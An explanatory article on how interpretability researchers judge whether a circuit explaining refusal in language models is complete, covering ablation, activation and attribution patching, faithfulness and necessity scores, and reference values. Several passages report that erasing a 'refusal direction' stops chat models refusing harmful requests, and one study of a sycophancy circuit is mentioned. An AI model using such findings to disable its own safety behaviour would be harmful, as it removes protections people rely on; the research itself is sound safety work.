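# Judging whether an explanation is complete when a safety behaviour is spread across hundreds of model components

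## What it means to explain a behaviour by its components

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Researchers studying language models usually start with one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or declining a harmful request, and look for the components that produce it. A component is any part of the model whose output researchers can isolate and change. If they succeed, they can list the components and explain what each one does.

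Some behaviours depend on a couple of dozen components, and a list of those is fairly easy to check. Others seem to come from hundreds, each adding a little. A list of the biggest contributors can then look convincing even when much of the behaviour comes from components that aren't on it.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running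 total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do most of the adding to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens by taking it from the stream at one token and adding a transformed version to the stream at another. Each attention layer has many heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that their outputs sum, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. An MLP layer works on one token position at a time and passes the vector there through thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers say a component "reads from" the stream when it computes something from the current total, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

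If e stands for the initial vector, h for the outputs of heads and m for the outputs of MLP layers, the stream at the end of the model is

x = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

To get the logit of a particular token, the model rescales x and takes its dot product with a fixed vector u that belongs to that token. A dot product of a sum is a sum of dot products, so the logit splits too:

u·x = u·e + u·h₁ + u·h₂ + … + u·m₁ + u·m₂ + …

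Each term is one component's direct effect on the logit. This is what allows anyone to say that a head supplied 5% of a behaviour. (The rescaling depends on the whole of x, so the split is exact only with the scale held fixed.)

A head in an early layer also changes the input to every later component, and most of its influence on the output may come through those components. Adding up direct effects therefore does not give the head's total effect, which researchers can find only by intervening on the model and observing the result.

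### Refusal and how researchers measure it

Developers train chat models to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Refusal is a good test case because it matters for safety and appears clearly in models that anyone can download and inspect.

One way to measure it uses only the first token of the answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, picked out the tokens that typically open a refusal in a given model and added up the probabilities of all of them. Call the total P. The refusal log-odds is then

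log(P / (1 − P))

which is 0 when a refusal and any other opening are equally likely, about 2.2 when P is 0.9 and about 4.6 when P is 0.99. It takes one run of the model, with no text to generate. It also registers small changes. If switching off a head lowers P from 0.99 to 0.98, the log-odds falls by 0.7, while the model still refuses nearly every time and a count of refusals would barely move. For behaviour that comes from many weak contributors this sensitivity is close to essential.

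The drawback is that an answer can open in one way and continue in another. Generating the full text and labelling it is slower but more accurate. Arditi and colleagues applied two labels. One was a phrase match, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The other was a safety judgement from Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta. The two labels don't always agree, since a garbled answer may contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues used a different classifier, WildGuard, and checked its labels by hand.

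### Ablation, patching and attribution

A chat model refuses to answer "How do I forge a passport?" but answers "How do I renew a passport?" A researcher might want to know whether a certain attention head contributes to this difference.

Ablation is a blunt way to test whether a head contributes to refusal. The researcher runs the model on the forgery question, replaces the head's output with a reference value that carries no information about the behaviour, lets later layers compute as usual, and measures the refusal log-odds. The reference value may be zero or the head's average output over many prompts. A large fall in the log-odds suggests that the head was contributing.

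Activation patching takes the reference value from another prompt. The researcher runs the renewal question and saves the head's output, then runs the forgery question with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the log-odds falls, the head carried part of the difference between the two questions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, class this as a test of what is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting the head's output from the forgery question into the renewal run instead tests whether that output is enough to cause refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can give very different results and that neither result implies the other.

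Patching detects only what differs between the prompts. Both questions are about passports and use the same chat format, so a head that handles the topic or the format will have much the same output in both runs. Swapping that output changes almost nothing, even if the model could not refuse without the head. Patching is therefore useful for isolating the response to harm, but it misses some of the components that a full list of what the model uses would include.

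The other problem is the amount of computation, because every component needs its own run on every prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied fairly small models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers. Patching each of 1,188 components on 1,000 prompts takes about 1.2 million runs. The same models had between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so patching each neuron instead would take hundreds of millions of runs.

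So most large searches rely on an estimate called attribution patching. Let a be a component's output in the ordinary run and a′ its output on the other prompt. A single backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient g for every component at once: the rate at which the refusal log-odds changes as each output shifts slightly. The attribution score is

g · (a′ − a)

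Attribution patching assumes that the slope at a holds all the way to a′, so its score can be badly wrong where the response curves. If the log-odds is flat near a but drops steeply further along, an important component scores near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that produce such misses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network reacts to the change. The curvature of the network as a whole was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting the component does little to predict the error.

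In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched components exactly on a few prompts and measured the error in each attribution score. They then used those errors to correct each component's average score over other prompts of the same task. On a fact-completion task, this cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. But they also point out that accurate scores for individual components do not show that a set of them, tested together, reproduces the behaviour.

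The choice of estimate also affects the result more than one would like. Li and Subramani ran two attribution methods on the same tasks and compared the top-ranked heads and MLP layers. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical sets), the overlap averaged 0.23. One of the methods gave sets that overlapped by 0.56 when applied to two different tasks.

### Circuits and the three demands on them

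A circuit is the set of components, or connections between them, that produces a behaviour according to an explanation. The rest of the model is its complement. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual method in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*: score every connection, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that preserves a target share of the behaviour, generally at least 80%. A researcher who sets the target at 80% accepts that up to a fifth of the behaviour may come from the complement.

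The standards for judging a circuit come largely from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, on sentences that introduce two people and then name one of them again. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". They explained this ability with a circuit of 26 heads and asked three things of it:

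- It should be faithful: with the complement ablated, the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model.
- It should be complete, containing every component the model uses for the task.
- It should be minimal, with no components that are irrelevant to the task.

Faithfulness is the easiest of these criteria to test, but it doesn't show that an explanation is complete. If a model has two separate sets of heads that can each produce the behaviour, either set is faithful, but an explanation that names only one leaves out the other. Minimality guards against including too much, since the entire model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for anything it does but explains nothing. The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's performance but failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' completeness tests.

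### The search for a refusal circuit

In early experiments, Arditi and colleagues looked for a circuit behind refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with 1,024 attention heads. They patched between 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that shared one sentence form, and identified six heads. Inserting those heads' outputs from a harmful request was enough to make the model refuse a harmless one, at least haltingly, and doubling their strength made the refusals explicit. But when they suppressed the same heads on harmful requests, the model still refused strongly. The six heads could trigger refusal but were not necessary for it, so the model had to have other routes to refusal.

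Further patching and attribution gave the researchers a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They guessed that this was because developers add refusal late in training, which may only slightly adjust existing mechanisms rather than build a distinct new circuit. So they stopped looking for the components that produce refusal and instead examined what the residual stream looks like when the model is about to refuse.

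The refusal direction is the difference between the average residual stream on many harmful requests and the average on many harmless ones. The stream's dot product with this direction, scaled to length one, measures how strongly a given prompt expresses it. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction from the stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

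That result is much cleaner than the one from the six heads, but it answers a different question. Many components may write to a direction in the stream, and finding the direction does not show which components put it there in response to a harmful request or which ones turn it into the words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues were also careful about the name, since the direction might represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal itself. The list of components is still missing, and it seems long. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the ten strongest heads in one model account for only 45% of the heads' measured contribution to the direction, and that 67 heads account for 80%.

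### Why a missing part matters for safety

Suppose a developer finds a circuit for a dangerous behaviour, ablates it, and sees the behaviour disappear in testing. If the circuit was incomplete, components outside it may still be able to produce the behaviour, but the developer now believes the problem is solved. If the circuit for a behaviour worth keeping, such as refusal, is incomplete, someone who checks only that circuit after a model update will not notice damage to the other components that contribute to the behaviour.

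Joad and colleagues measured a remainder of this kind. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as being harmful, incomplete or beyond what the model can do. The directions were related but distinct. When they removed the direction computed from harmful requests, refusal of those requests collapsed, but refusal in the other categories stayed at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. The behaviour that remains after an edit therefore depends partly on which prompts the researchers used to find what they edited.

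Circuits have the same weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts in the experiment, and applying them to other prompts is a guess until tested. Rai and colleagues tested this on four simple tasks unrelated to refusal. They wrote several versions of each task, varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter, then found a circuit for each version and tried it on the others. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits carried over in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first item mentioned in a prompt preserved 93% of the behaviour on its own version and 27% when the question was about the eighth item.

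The six heads in Llama 2 were found using requests that all began "Tell me how to make". Harmful requests vary much more than that in topic and phrasing, and some people word them specifically to get past a model's training. In a preliminary check with other prompt templates, four heads turned up every time.

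## How faithfulness and completeness are calculated

To score a circuit, researchers measure the behaviour in four runs of the model and combine the results into two ratios. Faithfulness, F, is the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit keeps working. Necessity, N, is the share that disappears when only the circuit stops working. Let m be the measure of the behaviour, for instance the average refusal log-odds over a set of harmful requests. For a circuit C, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, write

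F(C) = (m(C only) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

N(C) = (m(clean) − m(C ablated)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

In practice the four terms are:

- m(clean), the score of the unmodified model.
- m(corrupt), the score when every component outputs its reference value. This is the floor.
- m(C only), the score when the circuit computes as usual and everything else outputs its reference value.
- m(C ablated), the score when the circuit outputs its reference value and everything else computes as usual.

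Subtracting the floor gives the ratios a meaningful zero. A refusal log-odds of 0 means only that the odds of refusal are even, so a circuit can score 0 and still contribute a lot to refusal.

The corrupted values usually come from a second prompt, as in activation patching. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tested whether a model picks the right verb after "The keys on the cabinet", and took the corrupted values from "The key on the cabinet", which needs a singular verb. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu kept the harmful requests and instead erased the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. This lowered the average refusal log-odds from 4.9 to −4.1 when they erased it at one layer, and to −12.6 when they erased it at every layer. If ablating a circuit lowers the log-odds by 4.5, its N is 50% with a floor of −4.1 but 26% with a floor of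 −12.6.

To run a circuit alone, Hanna and colleagues compute the model's components in order. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs. For each earlier component, they use its current output if the connection belongs to the circuit and its saved corrupted output otherwise. A component in the circuit therefore receives a partly corrupted input and may behave differently than in the full model.

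The result also depends on whether researchers keep single connections or whole components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared the two in five small models. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, rather than only the connections their search had picked, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

"Everything else" also needs a definition. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, consider only attention heads in their main experiments, so their floor is the score with all the heads patched and the MLP layers still computing. An F of 100% therefore covers only what the heads contribute, not what the MLP layers contribute. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) explicitly defines a circuit as complete within a chosen scope of components if ablating the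 circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole scope.

### An example with 620 components

Suppose a model's refusal log-odds is +5 on a harmful request and −4 with everything corrupted. The gap of 9 comes from 620 components: 20 strong ones that add 0.15 each, 3 in total, and 600 weak ones that add 0.01 each, 6 in total. Suppose also that the contributions add up, and that changing one component doesn't affect what another contributes. A researcher ranks the components and proposes the top 20 as the circuit.

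| Run | Refusal log-odds | Probability of opening with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | +5 | 99% |
| Top 20 ablated | +2 | 88% |
| Only the top 20 kept | −1 | 27% |
| Everything ablated | −4 | 2% |

F is (−1 + 4)/9 and N is (5 − 2)/9. Both come to 33%, the top 20's share of the signal. When contributions are purely additive, the two ratios are always equal.

F and N change when they are calculated from refusal rates instead of log-odds. If the model always takes the likelier kind of opening, and every request in the test set behaves like this one, it refuses 100% of the time with the top 20 ablated and 0% of the time with only the top 20 kept. F and N are then both 0% for the top 20, even though these are the strongest components in the model, and both 100% for the 600 weak components. The log-odds measures how much each group contributes, but the refusal rate depends only on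 whether the total is above or below zero.

Components in real models affect each other, so researchers have to run these tests. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) divides a model's answer exactly among its components, but warns that such a division is an accounting identity, since the contributions add up to the answer whichever components the explanation names. To test faithfulness, the study kept 67 named heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. Earlier positions ran as normal, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation.

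When components interact, F and N can differ widely. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also looked for a circuit behind sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One circuit of 9,776 connections had an N of 101% and an F of 17%. Removing it almost eliminated the sycophancy, but the circuit alone produced very little. They had to enlarge it to about 100,000 connections to raise F to 77%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Ablating the 20 top-ranked connections cut the score below 0.1, but the circuits that could do the task alone were often large. A chain behaves this way because breaking one link disables it, but one link alone does nothing. The opposite pattern, a high F with a low N, suggests redundancy.

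A high N may also mean only that the ablation damaged something the model uses for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues check for this by ablating the same circuit on other tasks. Their net score is N on the target task, capped at 100%, minus the average N on the other tasks. Negative values of N count as zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, one common ranking method matched the best methods on necessity in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, meaning that ablating the circuit hurt unrelated tasks more, on average, than the task it was supposed to explain. The same check would be useful when ablating a "refusal circuit" makes refusal disappear.

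### Scores above 100%

The formulas don't limit F or N to between 0 and 100%. Scores go over 100% when the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect-object task, where "Mary" should follow "John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues measured performance as the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averages 3.56 in the full model. Their 26-head circuit reaches 3.10. Without the two opposing heads, the circuit reaches 4.07, which is higher than the full model, but it is a less accurate description of how GPT-2 small does the task.

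N can also exceed 100%, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu leave such values unclipped. In one of their tests, the model refused 98% of harmful requests normally, 31% with the refusal direction erased everywhere, and 3% with only the circuit ablated. Calculated from those rates, N would be 142%. Leaving it unclipped seems right, because clipping would hide that the "fully corrupted" model did not have the lowest refusal rate.

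A small denominator can also push F outside the range of 0 to 100%. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) scored circuits on single multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question the model scored −0.04, the corrupted run −0.16 and the circuit 0.10, which gives an F of 215%. On another, the model scored lower on the real question (0.17) than on the corrupted one (0.39). The circuit scored 0.09, worse than both, and still got an F of 132%. On a third, F was −157%.

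They propose a bounded score that treats a miss in either direction alike:

1 − min(|1 − F|, 1)

It gives 0, 0.68 and 0 for the three questions. The 0.68 still seems too high for a circuit that did worse than both the model and the corrupted run. When the corruption hardly changes the model's output, or changes it in the wrong direction, there may be no behaviour on that prompt to explain, whichever formula is used.

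A circuit can score exactly 100% and still be incomplete. If it leaves out some components that promote the behaviour and others that oppose it equally, their effects cancel and F is unchanged.

### Where the 85% threshold comes from

Many papers call a circuit faithful once F reaches 85%. Hanna and colleagues set out to find circuits with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections that recovered at least 85% of its performance, but they don't derive the 85% figure from anything. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu adopted the 85% threshold as their criterion for refusal.

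In the example above, a circuit needs 485 of the 620 components to reach an F of 85%. The remaining 135 are all weak and together supply the missing 15%. But with just 121 components, at an F of about 44%, the log-odds turns positive and the model starts refusing again. So the 85% threshold has no particular connection to the point where the behaviour changes.

Where that point falls in a real model has to be measured. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared two refusal circuits of 10,699 connections each on the same prompts. One had an F of 85.6% and preserved 88% of the difference in refusal rate between the normal and the corrupted model. The other had an F of 71.1% and preserved 30%. A reader who saw only the F scores would probably expect the circuits to behave much more alike.

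Circuits that people study in detail may be far below the threshold. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) chose an 86-node circuit because it was small enough to annotate by hand, and it had an F of 0.21. Their interpretation of those nodes may well be right, but the circuit leaves out about four fifths of the behaviour.

Minimality has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues count a head v as part of the circuit if, for some set K of other heads, removing v after removing K noticeably changes the score. All 26 of their heads passed, each with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. In the 620-component example, a strong component accounts for 1.7% of the gap and a weak one for 0.11%. A 1% threshold would keep the 20 strong components and exclude the 600 weak ones, which together account for two thirds of the gap.

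### The subset test

Wang and colleagues' definition of completeness is much stricter than either ratio. Take any subset K of the circuit C and ablate it twice, once in the circuit running alone and once in the whole model M. The two should still perform alike. The incompleteness score for K is

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

and a complete circuit keeps it small for every K. A circuit that leaves out its own duplicate fails this test. With K set to the whole named circuit, the explanation has nothing left to run, while the model carries on with the duplicate, so the difference is large.

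Faithfulness and necessity are special cases of this test. If K is empty, the test compares the circuit with the full model, which measures faithfulness. If K is all of C, it compares a fully ablated model with one that has lost only the circuit, which measures necessity. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that completeness therefore implies both sufficiency and necessity. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two scores cover only two of the possible subsets.

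If contributions are purely additive, the other choices of K add no information. For the top 20 in the example, the incompleteness score is 6 whatever K is, because ablating K lowers both runs by the same amount and the 600 missing components still account for the difference. The score varies with K only if components interact, so looking for a K that gives a high score means looking for interactions that the circuit gets wrong.

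Nobody can check every K. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and each needs two runs over the whole set of prompts. Every additional head doubles the number. For 620 components it has 187 digits. Wang and colleagues therefore searched in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed whole classes of heads, such as all those that copy the answer to the end of the sentence.
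- They built subsets greedily. Starting from an empty K, they drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random, added the one that did most to raise the incompleteness score, and repeated. They ran this ten times and kept the worst sets.

Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found subsets with scores up to 3.09, meaning that with those heads removed, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 87% of the model's full logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues list four such sets, each with four to seven heads from several classes. One combines two heads that copy the answer, two that respond to repeated patterns and one that attends to the previous token. The researchers could not say what such sets have in common, so they knew the circuit was incomplete but did not know what was missing.

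Random sampling may have missed them because a random subset contains about half of the circuit. Removing that much may severely impair both the circuit and the model, which makes the difference between them small. Finding a bad K proves that a circuit is incomplete, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it is complete, and very weak evidence when the search tried only ten of 67 million subsets.

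Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the two opposing heads, the backup heads that take over when others fail, and a few more heads. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, because its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. The easier searches, over random subsets and whole classes, were still enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the model kept working after ablations that disabled the circuit. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

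A high incompleteness score can also be hard to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied the test to a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks entities in a text. The score could mean that the circuit lacked heads the model normally uses, or it could come from backup heads, which become active only after other heads are removed.

### The complement score

Later researchers mostly dropped the subset search because, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains, the result is unreliable when too few subsets are sampled. The paper recommends ablating the whole circuit instead and seeing what the model can still do.

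Marks and colleagues turn this into a score by applying the faithfulness formula to the complement:

(m(complement only) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

They call this completeness, although a lower score is better and the ideal is 0. With the same prompts and reference values, "complement only" and "C ablated" are the same run, so the score is 1 − N. The top 20 in the example have a completeness score of 67%, which is the share of refusal they don't explain.

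Papers use "completeness" in different senses, so a completeness figure means little without its formula. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it so that a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. They also use the word for a property of their attribution method, that the total score stays the same from layer to layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* uses it to mean whether the named heads still perform their function on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

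A complement score of 0 is also easier to reach than it sounds. Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, using learned features as components. Ablating only a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance, but reproducing most of that performance took dozens of features, though fewer than 100. A circuit made of only those few features would get a near-perfect complement score while leaving out most of what the model needs for the task, so the score is informative only alongside F. In a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both. That is much stronger evidence than either score alone, though it still covers only two of the subsets in Wang and colleagues' test.

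### Scores over all circuit sizes

All the scores so far are for a circuit of one size, and someone has to choose it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wanted to compare search methods without that choice affecting the result. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and measures F at each size. If k is the proportion of connections in the circuit and f(k) its faithfulness, two areas summarise the curve:

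CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the benchmark approximates them from the ten points. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. It measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so the ideal is 0. It suits researchers who want to describe everything the model does for a task, including the parts that work against the right answer. CMD is more relevant for judging completeness.

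The curve also shows how a behaviour is distributed across components. In the 620-component example, with k as a proportion of components, F climbs steeply to 33% over the top 3%, then rises slowly in a straight line to 100%. The bend in the curve marks where the concentrated part of the behaviour ends and the diffuse part begins. A single threshold, such as "faithful at 485 components", doesn't show this bend. The exact CMD is 0.35. If the top 20 components carried the whole signal, F would reach 100% at the same 3% and the CMD would be about 0.02.

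In the benchmark's results for Llama-3.1-8B, the best methods reached a CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task and 0.18 on the harder set of school science questions. Random circuits in that model scored 0.74 to 0.75. The calculation gives 0.75 if a circuit recovers nothing until it has more than half of the connections. If contributions were purely additive, a random half of the components would recover about half of the behaviour. The benchmark's figures therefore suggest that the connections depend heavily on each other, though differently shaped recovery curves can give the same CMD.

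Each summary has its own distortions. CPR keeps rising when circuits overshoot the model. The method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, although circuits that matched the model at every size would score 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared that method's circuits with their own by adding up 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task. A perfect total would be 12. The *Matryoshka attribution* circuits scored 1.0 and theirs scored 9.1.

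*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method may get a worse CMD for correctly identifying components with a strong negative effect and including them in its circuits. This happens because those components lower F. The objection has some force for small circuits, which may include these components before the ones that balance them. It seems less of a problem for larger circuits, where a complete account should contain both.

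The other difficulty is that both areas give every percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so circuits with up to 2% of the connections determine only 2% of the result, while those with more than half determine half of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead average F over sizes on a logarithmic scale and count anything above 100% as 100%. They show a case where this changes which of two rankings scores better. The first ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The second stayed at zero until circuits included about 1% of the components, then rose above 100%. The second did better on CPR, by 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD, but the first did better on the logarithmic average, by 0.76 to 0.59.

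The logarithmic average suits a search for the smallest useful circuit. For diffuse behaviour, it gives less weight to the long, slow climb at the far end of the curve, which makes up two thirds of the signal in the 620-component example.

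## How replacement values, prompts and output measures change the score

Two research groups can test the same list of components for the same behaviour in the same model and still report very different values of F and N. The scores also depend on what each group puts in place of the missing outputs, which prompts it runs and how it scores the answers.

### Choosing a reference value

An ablated component still has to send something to the later layers. Suppose an attention head raises the refusal log-odds by 0.40 on an average harmful request and by 0.10 on an average harmless one. The first 0.10 is there whatever the request, and the other 0.30 is the head's response to harm. If nothing else in the model reacts, ablating the head on harmful requests has these effects:

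| Reference value | Contribution left in place | Fall in refusal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average over harmless requests | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average over an equal mix of both | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average over harmful requests | 0.40 | 0 |

Zero ablation measures everything the head adds, while replacing its output with its average on harmless prompts measures only its response to harm. Using the average on harmful prompts leaves that response in place, so the head looks irrelevant however much it contributes. Researchers can also use the head's output on a single other prompt, which is called resampling or activation patching. If that prompt is harmless, the average fall is 0.30 again, but the fall varies between pairs of prompts.

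The floor in the formulas also changes with the reference value. In a purely additive model, changing the reference value leaves N the same if every component has the same proportion of constant output, but changes N if the circuit's proportion differs from that of the rest of the model.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates the problem in a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its exact algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling puts the same information back, so the connection looks unnecessary. In an earlier comparison, three automatic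 search methods had scored lower because they missed connections that matter only under zero ablation, although the methods used resampling. Once Miller and colleagues matched the replacement values, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

For the indirect-object task, one recommendation is to use zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only cover how the model picks the right name. Refusal involves the same choice, such as whether to count heads that respond to the chat format.

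### How far published scores moved

Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested published circuits, starting with the 26 heads for the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% after replacing whole heads with averages, taking account of the token positions at which each head matters. Several small changes moved that figure:

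- Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. With token positions specified, the median was well over 100%, even though this setup best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.
- Resampled outputs gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the ones the circuit specifies, lowered the score consistently.
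- Averages taken over more prompts gave higher scores.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after the percentage calculation. Suppose the correct name leads by 4 and 0.5 on two prompts in the full model, and by 3 and 1.5 in the circuit. Averaging the leads first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

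The same choice can have opposite effects in different cases. Testing single connections raised the indirect-object score, but it greatly lowered accuracy in the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Readers also can't simply convert one kind of score into another.

In a circuit for recalling which of three sports a player is known for, resampling removed the right information and added wrong information. With every component set to its average, the model answered correctly about 33% of the time, which is chance. With every component resampled from another prompt, it answered correctly 0% of the time, because that prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model gave that sport. Taking replacements from a harmless request may affect refusal in the same way, by adding a signal to comply as well as removing the signal to refuse.

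Researchers haven't settled on a convention for replacement values. Arora and colleagues replace the complement with averages, while *Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes values from a corrupted prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists several objections to averages but uses them because a stricter test was much harder to satisfy. It also reports that averages lead to much more complete circuits than activation patching. This makes sense if the average covers varied text, since patching between two similar prompts leaves everything they share in place.

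More papers now repeat a test with other reference values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads behind this made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or an output matched to each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used four reference values to test a method for finding backup heads. The method's ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages. Some results therefore hold across reference values, but others don't. The 67-head circuit for in-context learning, for example, failed its test under one reference value.

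### Hundreds of replacements at once

Replacing one head's output usually leaves the residual stream close to something the model might produce anyway. Replacing hundreds may not, even if each replacement is reasonable on its own. Suppose each of 600 replacements shifts the stream by one unit. The total shift is about 24 units (the square root of 600) if the individual shifts point in unrelated directions, and 600 units if they all point the same way.

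Averaging also removes variation, because differences between prompts tend to cancel, so a stream made mostly of averages varies much less than a real one. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer, which can amplify whatever variation is left. With resampling, each replacement is a real output, but the stream then mixes two prompts, such as a request to forge a passport and a request to renew one. Later layers have never processed such a mixture, so their outputs may have little to do with how the model normally refuses.

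*Circuit Condensation* provides some evidence of this. It retrains models so that fewer connections carry a behaviour, then finds circuits by replacing the values of ablated connections with values from corrupted prompts. With averages instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits that withstood the change generally kept most of the model's connections. According to the paper, this is consistent with sensitivity that grows with the number of ablated connections, though it didn't isolate that as the cause.

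For a small circuit, this affects F much more than N. In the 620-component example, testing the top 20 for faithfulness means replacing the other 600, while the necessity test replaces only those 20. A low F may then mean that the circuit is incomplete or that it can't work properly in such an abnormal stream.

A high F can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studied how models handle less common languages and compared its circuits with heads that had scored near zero in the circuit search. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping only these low-scoring heads and setting all others to zero preserved more accuracy on several languages than keeping any other set tested. Yet removing the low-scoring heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, a high score under zero ablation may reflect redundancy or the removal of heads that were interfering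 with the task.

### Random sets as a control

Ablating any 20 heads will probably do some damage. To find out whether a particular 20 matter, researchers need to compare that damage with the damage from ablating a random 20. The random set should have the same number of heads in each layer as the original set, because a head affects everything after it and late heads have little after them.

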